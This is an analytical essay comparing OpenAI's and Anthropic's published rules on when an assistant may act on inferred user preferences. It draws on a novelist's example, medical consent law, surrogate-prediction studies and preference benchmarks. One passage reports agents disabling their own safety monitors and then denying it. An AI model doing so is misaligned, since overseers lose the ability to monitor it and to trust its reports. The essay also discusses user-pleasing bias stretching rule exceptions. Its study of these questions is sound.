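Anthropic wrote this rule about requests, and a guess is weaker evidence of what a user wants than a request is. If Claude should scrutinize Mara's request to drop a restriction, it has at least as much reason to scrutinize its own impression that she would like it dropped. The concern about pretence applies to impressions too, because a user who knows that an assistant relaxes its defaults after enough crude banter can use banter to get that result.

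Tightening a default can also do harm, as in the *IatroBench* case of the patient who got no tapering schedule. Anthropic acknowledges that excessive caution has drawbacks and lists needless caveats, unrequested moralising and refusals to engage with fiction among the failures it wants Claude to avoid. Loosening a default requires better evidence than tightening one, but the careful answer is not always right. This rule works best where any user could have requested the tightened behaviour. It is harder to justify an inference that leads an assistant to hide information from an adult, since she may never find out that there was something to ask for.

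OpenAI's ranking distinguishes less between loosening a default and tightening it. An operator can use the same level of authority to forbid a subject or to allow one, and a guideline gives way to context in either direction. Loosening can still be harder than tightening because OpenAI ranks some restrictions higher than others, with avoiding swearing at the bottom and avoiding erotica near the top.

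Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026), and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Under such a code, a belief that the user would be glad could hardly justify breaking a rule. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and the ranking alone does not determine which everyday defaults count as rules.

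### Mara's chapter

When Mara pastes in her chapter, both developers would probably allow the assistant to say that the second scene drags like hell. In October 2025, OpenAI classed avoiding swearing as a guideline, which context can override, and Mara has supplied plenty of context. Anthropic lets Claude swear a little with someone who curses a lot, as Mara clearly does.

It is less certain whether Mara's swearing justifies blunter phrasing. OpenAI now leaves most such details to the user's preferences, and it wants its model to carry those preferences over between conversations. Its model could reasonably drop the compliments if Mara had said she disliked them, but her swearing is weaker evidence. Anthropic lets users ask for harsh feedback, but Mara has not asked for it. Claude could still be a little franker with her than with a nervous beginner, and see how she reacts.

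Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, an assistant needs an explicit instruction to drop its default against gratuitous abuse. It could tell Mara "this paragraph is a mess" but could not mock her with "you write like a drunk", at least until she asks for a roast.

Neither developer lets Mara's manner change the model's assessment of the chapter. OpenAI does not want its model to slant its answers towards what it infers a user would like to hear. This plainly applies to flattery, and it ought to apply as well to undue harshness towards a user who seems to enjoy harsh criticism. Anthropic wants Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest. Claude can choose what to emphasise and how to phrase it, but Mara should end up with an accurate idea of how good the chapter is.

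### The painkiller

Both developers would keep the drug warning, whatever Mara meant by "skip the lecture". Both already discourage lectures. In October 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and disapproved of a reply that opens with ethical questions. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the new edition OpenAI tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Anthropic lists moralising among Claude's possible failures. Mara may therefore have asked only for what the assistant should have been doing anyway, so the remark gives it little reason to leave out a fact about alcohol.

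OpenAI protects the warning with some of its strongest rules. The October 2025 edition of those rules includes a root-level duty to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong, and a commitment that people using OpenAI's own products should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". The duty applies more directly to opioids, which can stop a person's breathing when combined with alcohol, than to some other painkillers, whose risks with alcohol build up over time. In either case, personalisation could not override the duty or the commitment.

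Anthropic reaches the same result but relies less on rank. It wants Claude to share relevant information without being asked and to leave out caveats that serve no purpose. The drug warning answers Mara's question, so it serves a purpose.

The developers do allow for evidence about what Mara knows. Anthropic gives Claude more latitude with a question about maximum doses if Claude has good evidence that the user is a doctor. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, and the assistant says it will assume he is a beginner because they have not discussed chainsaws before. If they had, it could presumably have assumed something else. A person's history can therefore change the safety advice she gets, but the relevant part is her experience with chainsaws or drugs.

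The question may also be about the detective in chapter nine. OpenAI advises giving a robust answer to an unclear request and stating any assumptions. The assistant could say what the combination of pills does to a person, which would be useful whether Mara is holding them or the detective is holding them in the story.

### The love scene

The two developers differ most over the love scene, although neither lets Mara's taste decide it. In October 2025 OpenAI put its rule against erotica at the system level, where no user or operator can override it. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, OpenAI approves of a reply that builds up the tension and leaves out the explicit detail. Since that user's stated preference was not enough to change the rule, an inferred one could not be either.

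However, the rule makes an exception for scientific, historical, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate. Mara cannot use her manuscript to override the rule, but it may be evidence that the exception covers her, since a serious novel is clearly an artistic context. The story on the train is also fiction, though, and OpenAI does not explain why one piece of fiction would qualify and another would not. It also warns that lower-level content, such as a user's messages, should not influence how the assistant interprets higher-level rules. The assistant therefore has to use the manuscript to judge what sort of request Mara is making, without letting her enthusiasm change how it interprets "artistic".

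Ranked rules have this problem in general. A developer can forbid context from overriding a rule and still need context to decide when the rule applies. An assistant biased toward pleasing its user can then reach the forbidden result by interpreting an exception too broadly.

OpenAI's rules also let the assistant correct the grammar of an explicit scene Mara has written herself, or translate it, as long as it adds no new explicit material. The reasoning is that she already has the content, so transforming it creates little extra risk. Her text also shows what she wants, which the assistant would otherwise have had to guess.

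Under Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, Claude would consider the operator's instructions and the nature of the product as well as Mara. An operator that runs a fiction-writing service can make darker and more adult themes appropriate than they would be on a homework site. But operators must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the September 2025 version prohibited sexually explicit content. Claude would probably convey the emotion in the scene with little physical detail, much as OpenAI's model would. Whether Mara can have a more explicit scene depends on what Anthropic and the operator allow, and learning more about her wouldn't change that.

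OpenAI's rules may also change. In a comment in the October 2025 edition, OpenAI said that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Such a mode would let adults decide for themselves, so their preferences would count for much more. This would happen because OpenAI had given permission, not because anyone had learned more about users' tastes.

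### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and repeated this in October 2026. The rules describe the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and ChatGPT may treat Mara quite differently.

*SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave. A program wrote prompts to probe each statement, and language models judged the answers. The study checked whether a developer's rules, its model's answers and its own model's judgments of those answers agree. This is a modest standard, since a developer's model might be expected to pass when another model from the same developer judges its answers. The study still found gaps of up to 20 percent. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule about being rationally optimistic by making unrealistic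 promises. The models are now old, so the figure is better evidence that models can fail to follow published rules than of how often current models break them.

More recent failures have involved permission directly. Constantin notes that a week before the new edition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents in two such cases mistook routine instructions about something else for permission to weaken the monitoring. An assistant makes the same mistake, with less at stake, when it takes "skip the lecture" as permission to drop a drug warning.

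Testing the rules on inference would need more than a single prompt, because a violation only shows up when the model has a conversation history to infer from. A tester could give a model the same request with and without Mara's eight weeks of conversation and compare the responses. The history should affect whether the model swears, but not its drug warning or its verdict on the chapter. The tester could then add an explicit instruction that conflicts with the history, such as a request for formal language, and check which one the model follows.

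The model also has to learn what the rules require in difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticizes the October 2026 edition on this point, arguing that in many of its new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model can tell which one was decisive. He otherwise considers the document solid and much like its predecessor.

Some of the examples seem open to this criticism. Cornelißen describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details on a bill have changed. It should obviously ask, because the payment may be fraudulent, the money may be hard to recover, and the user never approved the new account. The example would not help an assistant that faced only one of these problems. The older pair about the slow typist and the balding professor has a similar flaw. The professor was the target of the jokes and had asked for them,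 whereas the coworker was absent and had agreed to nothing.

The lava cake example is more useful. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI marks two opposite replies as violations: placing the order without comment, which ignores the user's earlier request, and flatly refusing, which gives it too much weight. A model can learn from this how much weight to give an old instruction. In a comparable example about feedback, a user who swears constantly but has never asked for harsh criticism might paste in her first chapter with the single word "Thoughts?" OpenAI would have to say which parts of the reply her swearing may change.

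## Whether a correct guess about a wish amounts to consent

Under OpenAI's rules, an inferred preference can displace a guideline but nothing that ranks higher. Anyone who finds this too strict can offer a simple argument:

1. Defaults exist to serve what users want.
2. A good inference shows what this user wants.
3. So acting on a good inference serves the user as well as acting on her instruction would.

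The last line depends on a further premise, that an instruction does nothing except inform the assistant of a wish. If that is true, it hardly matters how the assistant learns of the wish. But if an instruction does something more, even a perfect guess about the wish is not a full substitute for it.

### The case for acting on a good guess

Many people never say what they want, even when a great deal depends on it. An advance directive records what treatment a person would accept if she lost the ability to decide. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that many people never complete one and seldom discuss their wishes, although US law has required since 1990 that patients be told about the option. People who don't record whether they would want a ventilator are unlikely to look for a setting that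 controls compliments, so an assistant that waited for stated wishes would mostly serve people who like adjusting settings.

Asking also has drawbacks. Mara came to finish a novel, and every question about how she would like her answer delays it. Some people would also rather not decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* records the complaint that many patients want their physicians to make certain decisions for them. The complaint is old. One of Plato's characters mocks the doctor who stops to explain things: "you are not healing the sick man, but you are educating him".

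The best argument on this side is that keeping a default is also a guess. Nobody asked Mara whether she wanted praise mixed in with her criticism. The assistant includes it because most people like it, but after eight weeks it has much better evidence about her than about most people. If it keeps adding praise anyway, it acts on a guess about strangers when it could act on a guess about her.

### What users want, and how well anyone can guess it

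Only some defaults exist just to serve what users want. Others, such as the rule against explicit scenes, also protect other people. The argument therefore applies only to defaults that exist for the user's own sake, such as polite feedback and drug warnings. Even for these, "what users want" is ambiguous, since Mara may not want the drug warning but does want to stay alive.

How well can anyone guess another person's wishes from long acquaintance? Medicine has studied this carefully, because doctors often treat people who cannot speak for themselves. Most US states then turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard goes by the name of substituted judgment. In a review published in 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which researchers asked patients what they would want in various imagined emergencies,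 and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than next of kin, and talking the matter over beforehand did not help. (The evidence on talking is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion went with a 29% increase in accuracy.)

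Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%.

The rule is in effect a default, since it treats everyone in the same situation alike, and the people who knew the patients best predicted their wishes no more accurately than it did. Personal knowledge may still be useful, because surrogates may use it badly or mix in what they would want themselves. But the result weakens the idea that a guess about Mara must be better than a guess about strangers merely because it is about Mara.

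Predictions can also be accurate overall but mostly wrong about people with unusual wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates predicted correctly in 96% of cases whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, mainly because nearly everybody wanted it. Five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted only one of those refusals. After correcting for chance, the researchers found poor agreement in all four of their scenarios. Anyone who relaxes a default because of an inference is assuming that this user differs from most, so accuracy on users who resemble the majority is weak evidence that the inference is right.

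Computers might predict patients' wishes better. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of the treatments large numbers of people would want to estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested instead training a language model further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records to form a "digital psychological twin", which doctors could question about her treatment. An assistant with eight weeks of saved conversation could attempt something similar for Mara.

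No one had finished testing such a twin by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They point to a related prototype, built with other machine-learning methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as human surrogates. They also cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had language models imitate them. On a general survey of attitudes, the imitations matched the people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Because people's own answers also change a little, even a perfect record of what someone wanted one month is only a fairly good guide to what they want the next.

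How often assistants infer everyday preferences correctly is an empirical question. But even if the guess about Mara is right, the argument still depends on the unstated premise that an instruction from her would only have ensured that the assistant was right about what she wanted.

### What a consent contains

A doctor who correctly guesses what a patient wants still needs her informed consent to treat her. *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* lists seven elements of such consent from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The patient must be competent to decide and must decide voluntarily. She must receive the material facts and a recommended plan, and understand both. She must then decide in favour of the plan and authorise it.

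A correct guess can match the decision Mara would reach, but it is not consent. Nobody has told her anything, so she has not understood or authorised anything. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* makes the general point that a competent and willing person must also understand what she is authorising. This matters most with the painkiller. Mara may sincerely dislike warnings, but she formed that dislike without knowing what the painkiller's warning contains.

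People can, however, consent without saying yes, and lawyers and philosophers distinguish several ways in which they do so, or in which others treat them as if they had:

| Kind of consent | What the person has done | In medicine | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | Said or written that she agrees | Signs a form | "Be brutal about this chapter" |
| Implied, or tacit | Acted in a way that means yes in the circumstances | Holds out her arm for a blood test | Asks for a realistic pirate, and so for swearing |
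| Apparent | Acted in a way that others reasonably take for a yes, whatever she privately thinks | Holds out her arm while silently objecting | Clicks "approve" without reading the list |
| Presumed | Nothing, but others proceed unless she objects | Has not opted out of organ donation | Has not turned off a jokey tone that the product switched on |
| Hypothetical | Nothing, but she would agree if someone could ask her | Arrives unconscious after an accident | Would say yes to fewer compliments |

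Critics of presumed consent call it a myth or a fiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because failing to carry a card that forbids organ donation is not a way of agreeing to it. Defenders can answer that they never meant the person had agreed, only that she would have. This answer defends presumed consent by turning it into hypothetical consent.

An accurate inference about Mara's taste in feedback also belongs in the bottom row, because the assistant is predicting something she has not said. An inference from the pirate request may be equally probable, but it belongs higher up because the user has asked for something and the assistant is working out what her request includes.

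### A raised arm and the wrong ear

Courts have had to decide when conduct can express consent without words. In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1891, Mary O'Brien sued the shipping line because its surgeon had vaccinated her on a voyage from Queenstown to Boston. Boston detained or vaccinated emigrants who arrived without a certificate of protection against smallpox, and notices around the ship explained this in various languages. About 200 women lined up below deck, and the surgeon examined their arms and vaccinated those who had no mark from an earlier vaccination. O'Brien told him that she had been vaccinated but it had left no mark. He said he should vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. She never told him she objected, and at quarantine she used the certificate he had given her.

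The court found no assault. The surgeon could go only by her "overt acts", and if these indicated consent he was justified, "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been".

O'Brien raised her arm to a man who had just told her what he proposed to do with it, so although she never said yes, the case supports acting on inferred wishes less than it first appears to. Mara's swearing was not a response to any proposal about her feedback, let alone about painkillers. The court's reasoning is also a reason not to act on an inferred wish without asking, because if a patient's hidden objection doesn't affect whether she consented, her hidden wish can hardly do so. Had O'Brien kept her arms folded while privately wanting a certificate, the surgeon would not have been entitled to vaccinate her.

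The court may have been wrong about O'Brien herself. She had half objected, refusing would have meant trouble at the port, and the court let the surgeon presume that she understood what vaccination was for. A modern doctor would have to do more to make sure she understood. Conduct can show that a person agreed without showing that the agreement was informed or free.

*Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, is closer to the problem of a correct guess. A patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in worse condition than the right, which was better than he had expected. He therefore operated skilfully on the left ear. The patient said the operation had damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive.

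The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the order for a new trial but refused to find for the surgeon. It held that a patient who agrees to an operation authorises her doctor to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". It left a jury to decide whether she had consented to the second operation. If she had not consented and nothing else justified the operation, it was an assault and battery, even though the surgeon was careful and meant well.

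The court said that the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith should affect the damages. So a good guess doesn't amount to consent, though it can reduce what someone owes for acting without it.

The surgeon also argued that the patient's family doctor was in the room, agreed with the diagnosis and raised no objection. The court answered that she had brought him along to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed she had authorised him to change the plan. An assistant that relied on Mara's "skip the lecture" would be making a similar argument, because it would be using her remark for a purpose other than hers.

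*Mohr* also suggests an answer to the claim that keeping a default is itself a guess. A surgeon who leaves the left ear alone does so because the patient has not given him permission to operate on it, whatever he thinks she would prefer. Similarly, where a default reflects the absence of permission, an assistant can keep it without any opinion about what the user wants. This reasoning does not apply to politeness, because an assistant has to address Mara in some tone and she has not authorised a particular one, so the better guess about her preference is the better choice.

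The court allowed for emergencies, in which a doctor may treat an unconscious person whose life or limb is at risk, or extend an operation to deal with a dangerous condition that nobody foresaw. In both cases the patient cannot answer and waiting could do serious harm. Mara is at her keyboard, so the assistant can ask her.

### Does consent happen in the mind?

The courts may look for overt acts only because judges cannot read minds. If assistants became very good at reading minds, the overt act might no longer matter. Whether it would still matter depends on what consent is, and philosophers disagree about that.

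Heidi Hurd describes consent as "an act of will", a mental state that may or may not be expressed outwardly. Larry Alexander has defended a similar view, on which a person consents by resolving to give up her moral complaint against what someone else does. Tom Dougherty holds that consent also requires behaviour that expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports Dougherty's view in medicine, where consent seems to need some outward expression, if only that the patient does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. But a patient must also understand and choose freely, so her mental state still matters, and some philosophers therefore combine the two views.

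Hurd's view gives more support to an assistant that correctly infers consent without being told. If Mara has decided that the assistant may drop the compliments but hasn't said so, she has already consented, and an assistant that infers this has discovered real consent. If the assistant is mistaken, she hasn't consented, and its developer can at most argue that the mistake was reasonable.

However, people often have a preference without having made a decision. The landlord's liking for dogs doesn't mean he has decided to let his tenant keep one. Mara might be delighted by harsher feedback but never have considered whether the assistant should give it, in which case there is no act of will to detect. Most of what an assistant can gather from somebody's manner is about what would please them, but on Hurd's view it would need to learn what they have decided.

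On Dougherty's view, the silent inference does not establish consent even when Mara has decided, because she has not expressed her decision to anyone. Whether she has consented depends on what her conduct means to people who share the relevant conventions. A patient who holds out her arm consents by a convention that everyone in the clinic knows. The conventions for talking to assistants are new, and people can't signal through a convention they don't know, so few users could be asking for harsher criticism by swearing at a fictional gangster.

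The dispute between Hurd and Dougherty therefore matters mainly when a user has silently decided to allow something. If the user would merely be pleased by it, neither account lets the assistant treat that preference as permission.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Bioethicists debating patient preference predictors have argued over the same question of whether an accurate prediction justifies acting on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual part of substituted judgment, what the patient would have chosen, from the moral claim that her surrogate ought to choose it. A better predictor helps answer only the factual question.

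Rid and Wendler considered different levels of authority for their predictor, which Funer and Hempeler (2026) summarise in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. The predictor could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, set a weak default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or set a strong default that gives way only to compelling reasons to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values.

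Critics objected that a prediction from demographic data might be correct and still fail to respect the patient, because her own reasons would play no part in it. The personalised version is meant to meet this objection by drawing on things the patient herself wrote or did. Some critics also doubt that a machine can appreciate anyone's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of people. Doctors would listen to a husband who remembered that his wife would refuse a treatment, even if he had never understood why.

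Mainz, a philosopher at Aarhus, raised a different objection based on what he calls higher-order preferences, since people may care how others find out what they want. A patient might be content with the treatment and still hate that a program had worked out her preference from her old posts. Users of an assistant can feel the same about their saved conversations. Earp and colleagues answer that people should decide in advance whether to have a predictor and which information it may use, so that using it would be an exercise of self-determination.

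This is a good answer, and it can apply to an assistant too. Mara could say "use your judgment about tone", which would authorise the assistant's later guesses about tone. Bioethicists usually object when a patient tells the doctor to do whatever he thinks best, and they press for consent to particular things, although they find a waiver easier to accept if the patient can withdraw it at any time. Mara can easily withdraw permission to choose adjectives, but if she has let the assistant manage her inbox, some messages may already be gone by the time she withdraws that permission.

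In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) denies that giving patients the "right" treatment is the same as respecting their autonomy. He would rather justify tools that predict patients' preferences by other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity or taking a burden off the family. He also argues that if a presumed wish is enough to respect the autonomy of a patient who cannot choose, it ought to be enough for one who can. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that the patient would prefer it.

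In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) say in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different circumstances. When a person can choose, her choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines it even when the deception suits her values. When she can't, doctors should follow any advance directive before turning to her more general values and preferences. They think acting on inferred values respects her more than relying solely on other people's judgment of what is good for her.

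This argument seems to succeed as a defence of predictors for unconscious patients, but it gives almost no support to an assistant that acts on unstated inferences, because it depends on the patient being unable to answer. Earp and colleagues do not offer prediction as a substitute for asking somebody who is awake. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility that predictors might one day overrule the considered wishes of competent patients, but does not recommend it.

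Funer and Hempeler give two reasons why a stated wish ranks above a predicted one, even for patients who can no longer speak. The first is that a statement is more direct evidence, though a sufficiently accurate predictor might overcome that advantage. The second, which would hold however accurate predictors became, is that a person who signs an advance directive makes a decision and gives others authority to carry it out, as well as providing evidence of her wishes. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". This contradicts the hidden premise, because an instruction authorises the assistant to act on a wish as well as informing it of one.

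Schwan, another philosopher, distinguishes two concerns that people conflate when they talk about autonomy. Authenticity is whether a choice fits the person's commitments, and sovereignty is whether she controls what is hers to control. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, uses this distinction to explain why some of them see promise in tools that predict patients' preferences and others see none. A prediction can ensure that a choice fits the patient's commitments, but it cannot give her any control.

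An assistant's tasks divide in a similar way. When Mara reads criticism of her chapter, she mostly cares whether it suits her, and the assistant can achieve that by guessing well. But she cares who decides which of her emails to delete, and she might reasonably object to the assistant deciding for her even if she agreed with every deletion.

Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that a predictor should aim at treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. If a morbid fear of needles would have kept her from agreeing to an injection, for example, doctors should not treat the fear as her considered wish. That is sensible for someone in a coma. Applied to a user who can speak for herself, it would let an assistant set aside what she says in favour of what she supposedly values, which is the paternalism that OpenAI wants to avoid with the angry email.

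The debate has also produced a better use for predictions. Earp and colleagues (2026) report a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would then correct or approve while she still can. This would save her most of the work and leave the decision to her. Similarly, an assistant could ask Mara in one line whether she would like it to leave out the compliments from now on.

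### More risk, more proof

It would be absurd to ask whether a user consented to every comma, and medicine doesn't require full consent for everything either. When a patient silently holds out her arm for a blood test, the nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle. Surgery requires much fuller consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent has to be more robust when an intervention is riskier, has more impact, raises more controversial questions of value or affects a more private part of the body. The same is true when the practitioner has conflicting interests and works unsupervised. Assistants have conflicting interests too, because developers want users to like their products and training can reward likeable replies. An assistant that guesses a user would enjoy fewer restrictions is therefore not a neutral party.

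Many bioethicists, including Buchanan and Brock, apply a similar sliding scale to competence. The riskier a patient's choice, the more decision-making ability she must show before doctors accept it. A confused patient may be competent to accept a plaster but not to refuse a life-saving transfusion.

The objection is that the scale can make a person competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it. If accepting is safe and refusing is fatal, the patient needs little ability to accept and a lot to refuse, yet she has to understand the same facts in either case. A doctor who dislikes her answer can also raise the standard until she fails it, which leaves her with only the right to agree. Earp and colleagues cite an article in which two of them and a co-author argue that an apparently harmful refusal should not be decisive for finding a patient incompetent.

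One way to defend the scale is to apply it to the evidence. The ability that a patient needs stays the same, but doctors must be surer that she has it when a mistake would be serious. This version also suits assistants better, because the assistant's guess needs testing, not the user's mind. Requiring strong evidence of what Mara wants before deleting her email doesn't insult her. The asymmetry that looks unfair in a hospital is also reasonable here, because if the assistant is unsure whether she wants a warning left out, leaving it in overrides no decision of hers.

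The objection applies again if an assistant uses the scale against what a user has plainly said. Suppose Mara writes that she knows about the painkiller and alcohol and wants only the dose for her detective. An assistant that demands further proof of her competence, simply because it would prefer her to be careful, treats her as the doctor treats the patient who gives the wrong answer. The scale gives an assistant much more reason to distrust its guesses about what a user would permit than to distrust permission the user has given.

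### Silence, and the limits of the medical analogy

Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation relies on consent, it requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, and its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In the 2019 *Planet49* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that users of a lottery website did not validly consent to cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, because they might never have read the text beside it. These rules govern personal data, which includes what an assistant remembers about Mara, but they don't cover whether it may swear at her. The same reasoning still applies to an assistant that announces "I'll skip the safety notes from now on unless you object" and treats silence as consent.

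For most of what an assistant does, however, the comparison with medicine is too strict. The assistant doesn't touch the user's body, and she can put right the effects of most replies with her next message. People adapt to one another all day without asking permission. A friend who notices that Mara likes blunt talk becomes blunter, and she would find it strange if he asked for her consent first. Bluntness between friends doesn't require permission, so its absence doesn't matter. Even in a clinic, a doctor may not need consent to look at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk, though he would need it for a more intimate examination.

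The original argument therefore holds for defaults of style, where a good guess serves nearly as well as an instruction. It fails for the drug warning, but for a different reason from the one *Mohr* gives. An assistant that omits the warning withholds a fact Mara would need to decide whether she wanted the warning, though it does not intrude on anything that belongs to her.

Of everything in Mara's day, the assistant's work on her inbox is most like an operation, because she has given access for one purpose, she may not be watching, and some of the results could be permanent. If the assistant sets out to clear newsletters and finds 4,000 old drafts in a worse state, it is in roughly the same position as the surgeon when he looked into the left ear. It may well be right that the drafts should be deleted, but unlike the surgeon, it can ask her before it does anything to them.

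## How reliably assistants infer preferences

If a good guess is enough to relax a default about style, it matters how often assistants guess well. Recent models can recall almost everything a user has told them, but in tests of what users have left unsaid, they are right roughly half the time. They also often apply a preference they have understood correctly to unrelated requests.

### How an assistant forms a picture of its user

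Some of what an assistant knows about its user is ordinary text from the conversation or from memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many products add the same list of memories to every new conversation. If Mara's request to "skip the lecture" is on the list, the model reads it whether she asks about painkillers or commas.

The model also forms an internal picture of the user in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and uses to produce its next word. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the trait from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.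 The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

Changing the model's representation of the user changed its answers. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the model's answer included both direct and connecting flights. After they altered the activations to represent a poorer user, its answer was that there were no direct flights. An assumption about the user had changed a factual claim, and a real user would have had no reason to suspect it.

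The researchers also built a dashboard that showed people the model's picture of them while they chatted and let them correct it. Nineteen people tried it, and several were surprised that the model had such a picture. After six turns, the picture was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. This figure is only a rough guide, because Llama 2 is an old model and most of the participants were students or researchers. The model's answers tended to follow the picture even when it was wrong. For example, one man who had said nothing about his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses.

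Even with a correct picture of this kind, an assistant may not know what the user prefers. It could know Mara's age, gender and education and still have little idea how she wants feedback on her second scene.

### Recalling what the user said

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for how well models follow users' preferences. For example, a user mentions that she dislikes jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, asks what to do in New Orleans. A generic answer would recommend a jazz club. After ten unrelated turns, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

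Many models still had the information about the user's preferences but didn't use it. On questions about restaurants, a one-sentence reminder to consider those preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%, and OpenAI's o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, which scored 5%, but o1-preview still scored 98%. Prompts like this also sometimes led models to invent preferences the user had never expressed.

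A year later, simple recall was no longer much of an obstacle. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models user profiles with about 152 entries each, five of them preferences, and every model could retrieve every preference.

### Inferring what the user never said

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark that simulates up to 60 sessions between a user and an assistant. The model then gets a new request and must pick the one reply out of four that suits the user's current situation. Random guessing would score 25%, and leading models such as GPT-4.5 scored around 50%. They scored 60% to 70% when they only had to recall facts or track how a preference had changed, but 30% to 50% when they had to apply the user's latest situation to a new answer.

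Some of the answers scored as correct are debatable. One simulated user likes a yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule, and later mentions having no time to cook. The assistant is expected to infer that the user likes routine and to suggest weekly deliveries of boxed lunches. That inference may be right, but many people like a fixed exercise schedule without wanting their meals planned in advance. A low score on such a question could therefore reflect caution as well as a poor ability to infer preferences.

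*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the second version of the benchmark, relies mostly on indirect evidence. Its simulated users seldom say what they like, but they give clues in passing, such as when they ask for help with an email that mentions dinner. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored 37% to 48%. Removing irrelevant material, which cut the history to a quarter of its length, made no significant difference, so the difficulty lay mostly in interpreting the clues. It was also partly due to a lack of training, since a much smaller model that the researchers trained on this task reached 55%.

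The models inferred a preference correctly 48.9% of the time when it was typical of someone with the user's background, and 33.0% of the time when it went against the stereotype. Like the relatives of stroke patients, they were worst at predicting the preferences of unusual people, who are the users most likely to want a default relaxed. Scores also varied by subject and were lowest for physical health, at 32.9%.

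*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic data. It started with anonymised records of what people had liked, saved or skipped on social media, which a model expanded into the digital lives of 200 users. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching a user's history, scored 53.7% overall. That total includes tasks such as ranking posts and summarising messages, which have little to do with an assistant's defaults. On ordinary questions where knowing the user's unstated motive would help the model answer, scores ranged from 41.9% to 65.5%.

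Stronger models released since then still have this problem. *JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) tested 54 models on inferring implicit preferences from records of real people's daily lives, with some synthetic events mixed in. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same release, but even the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far from mastering the task.

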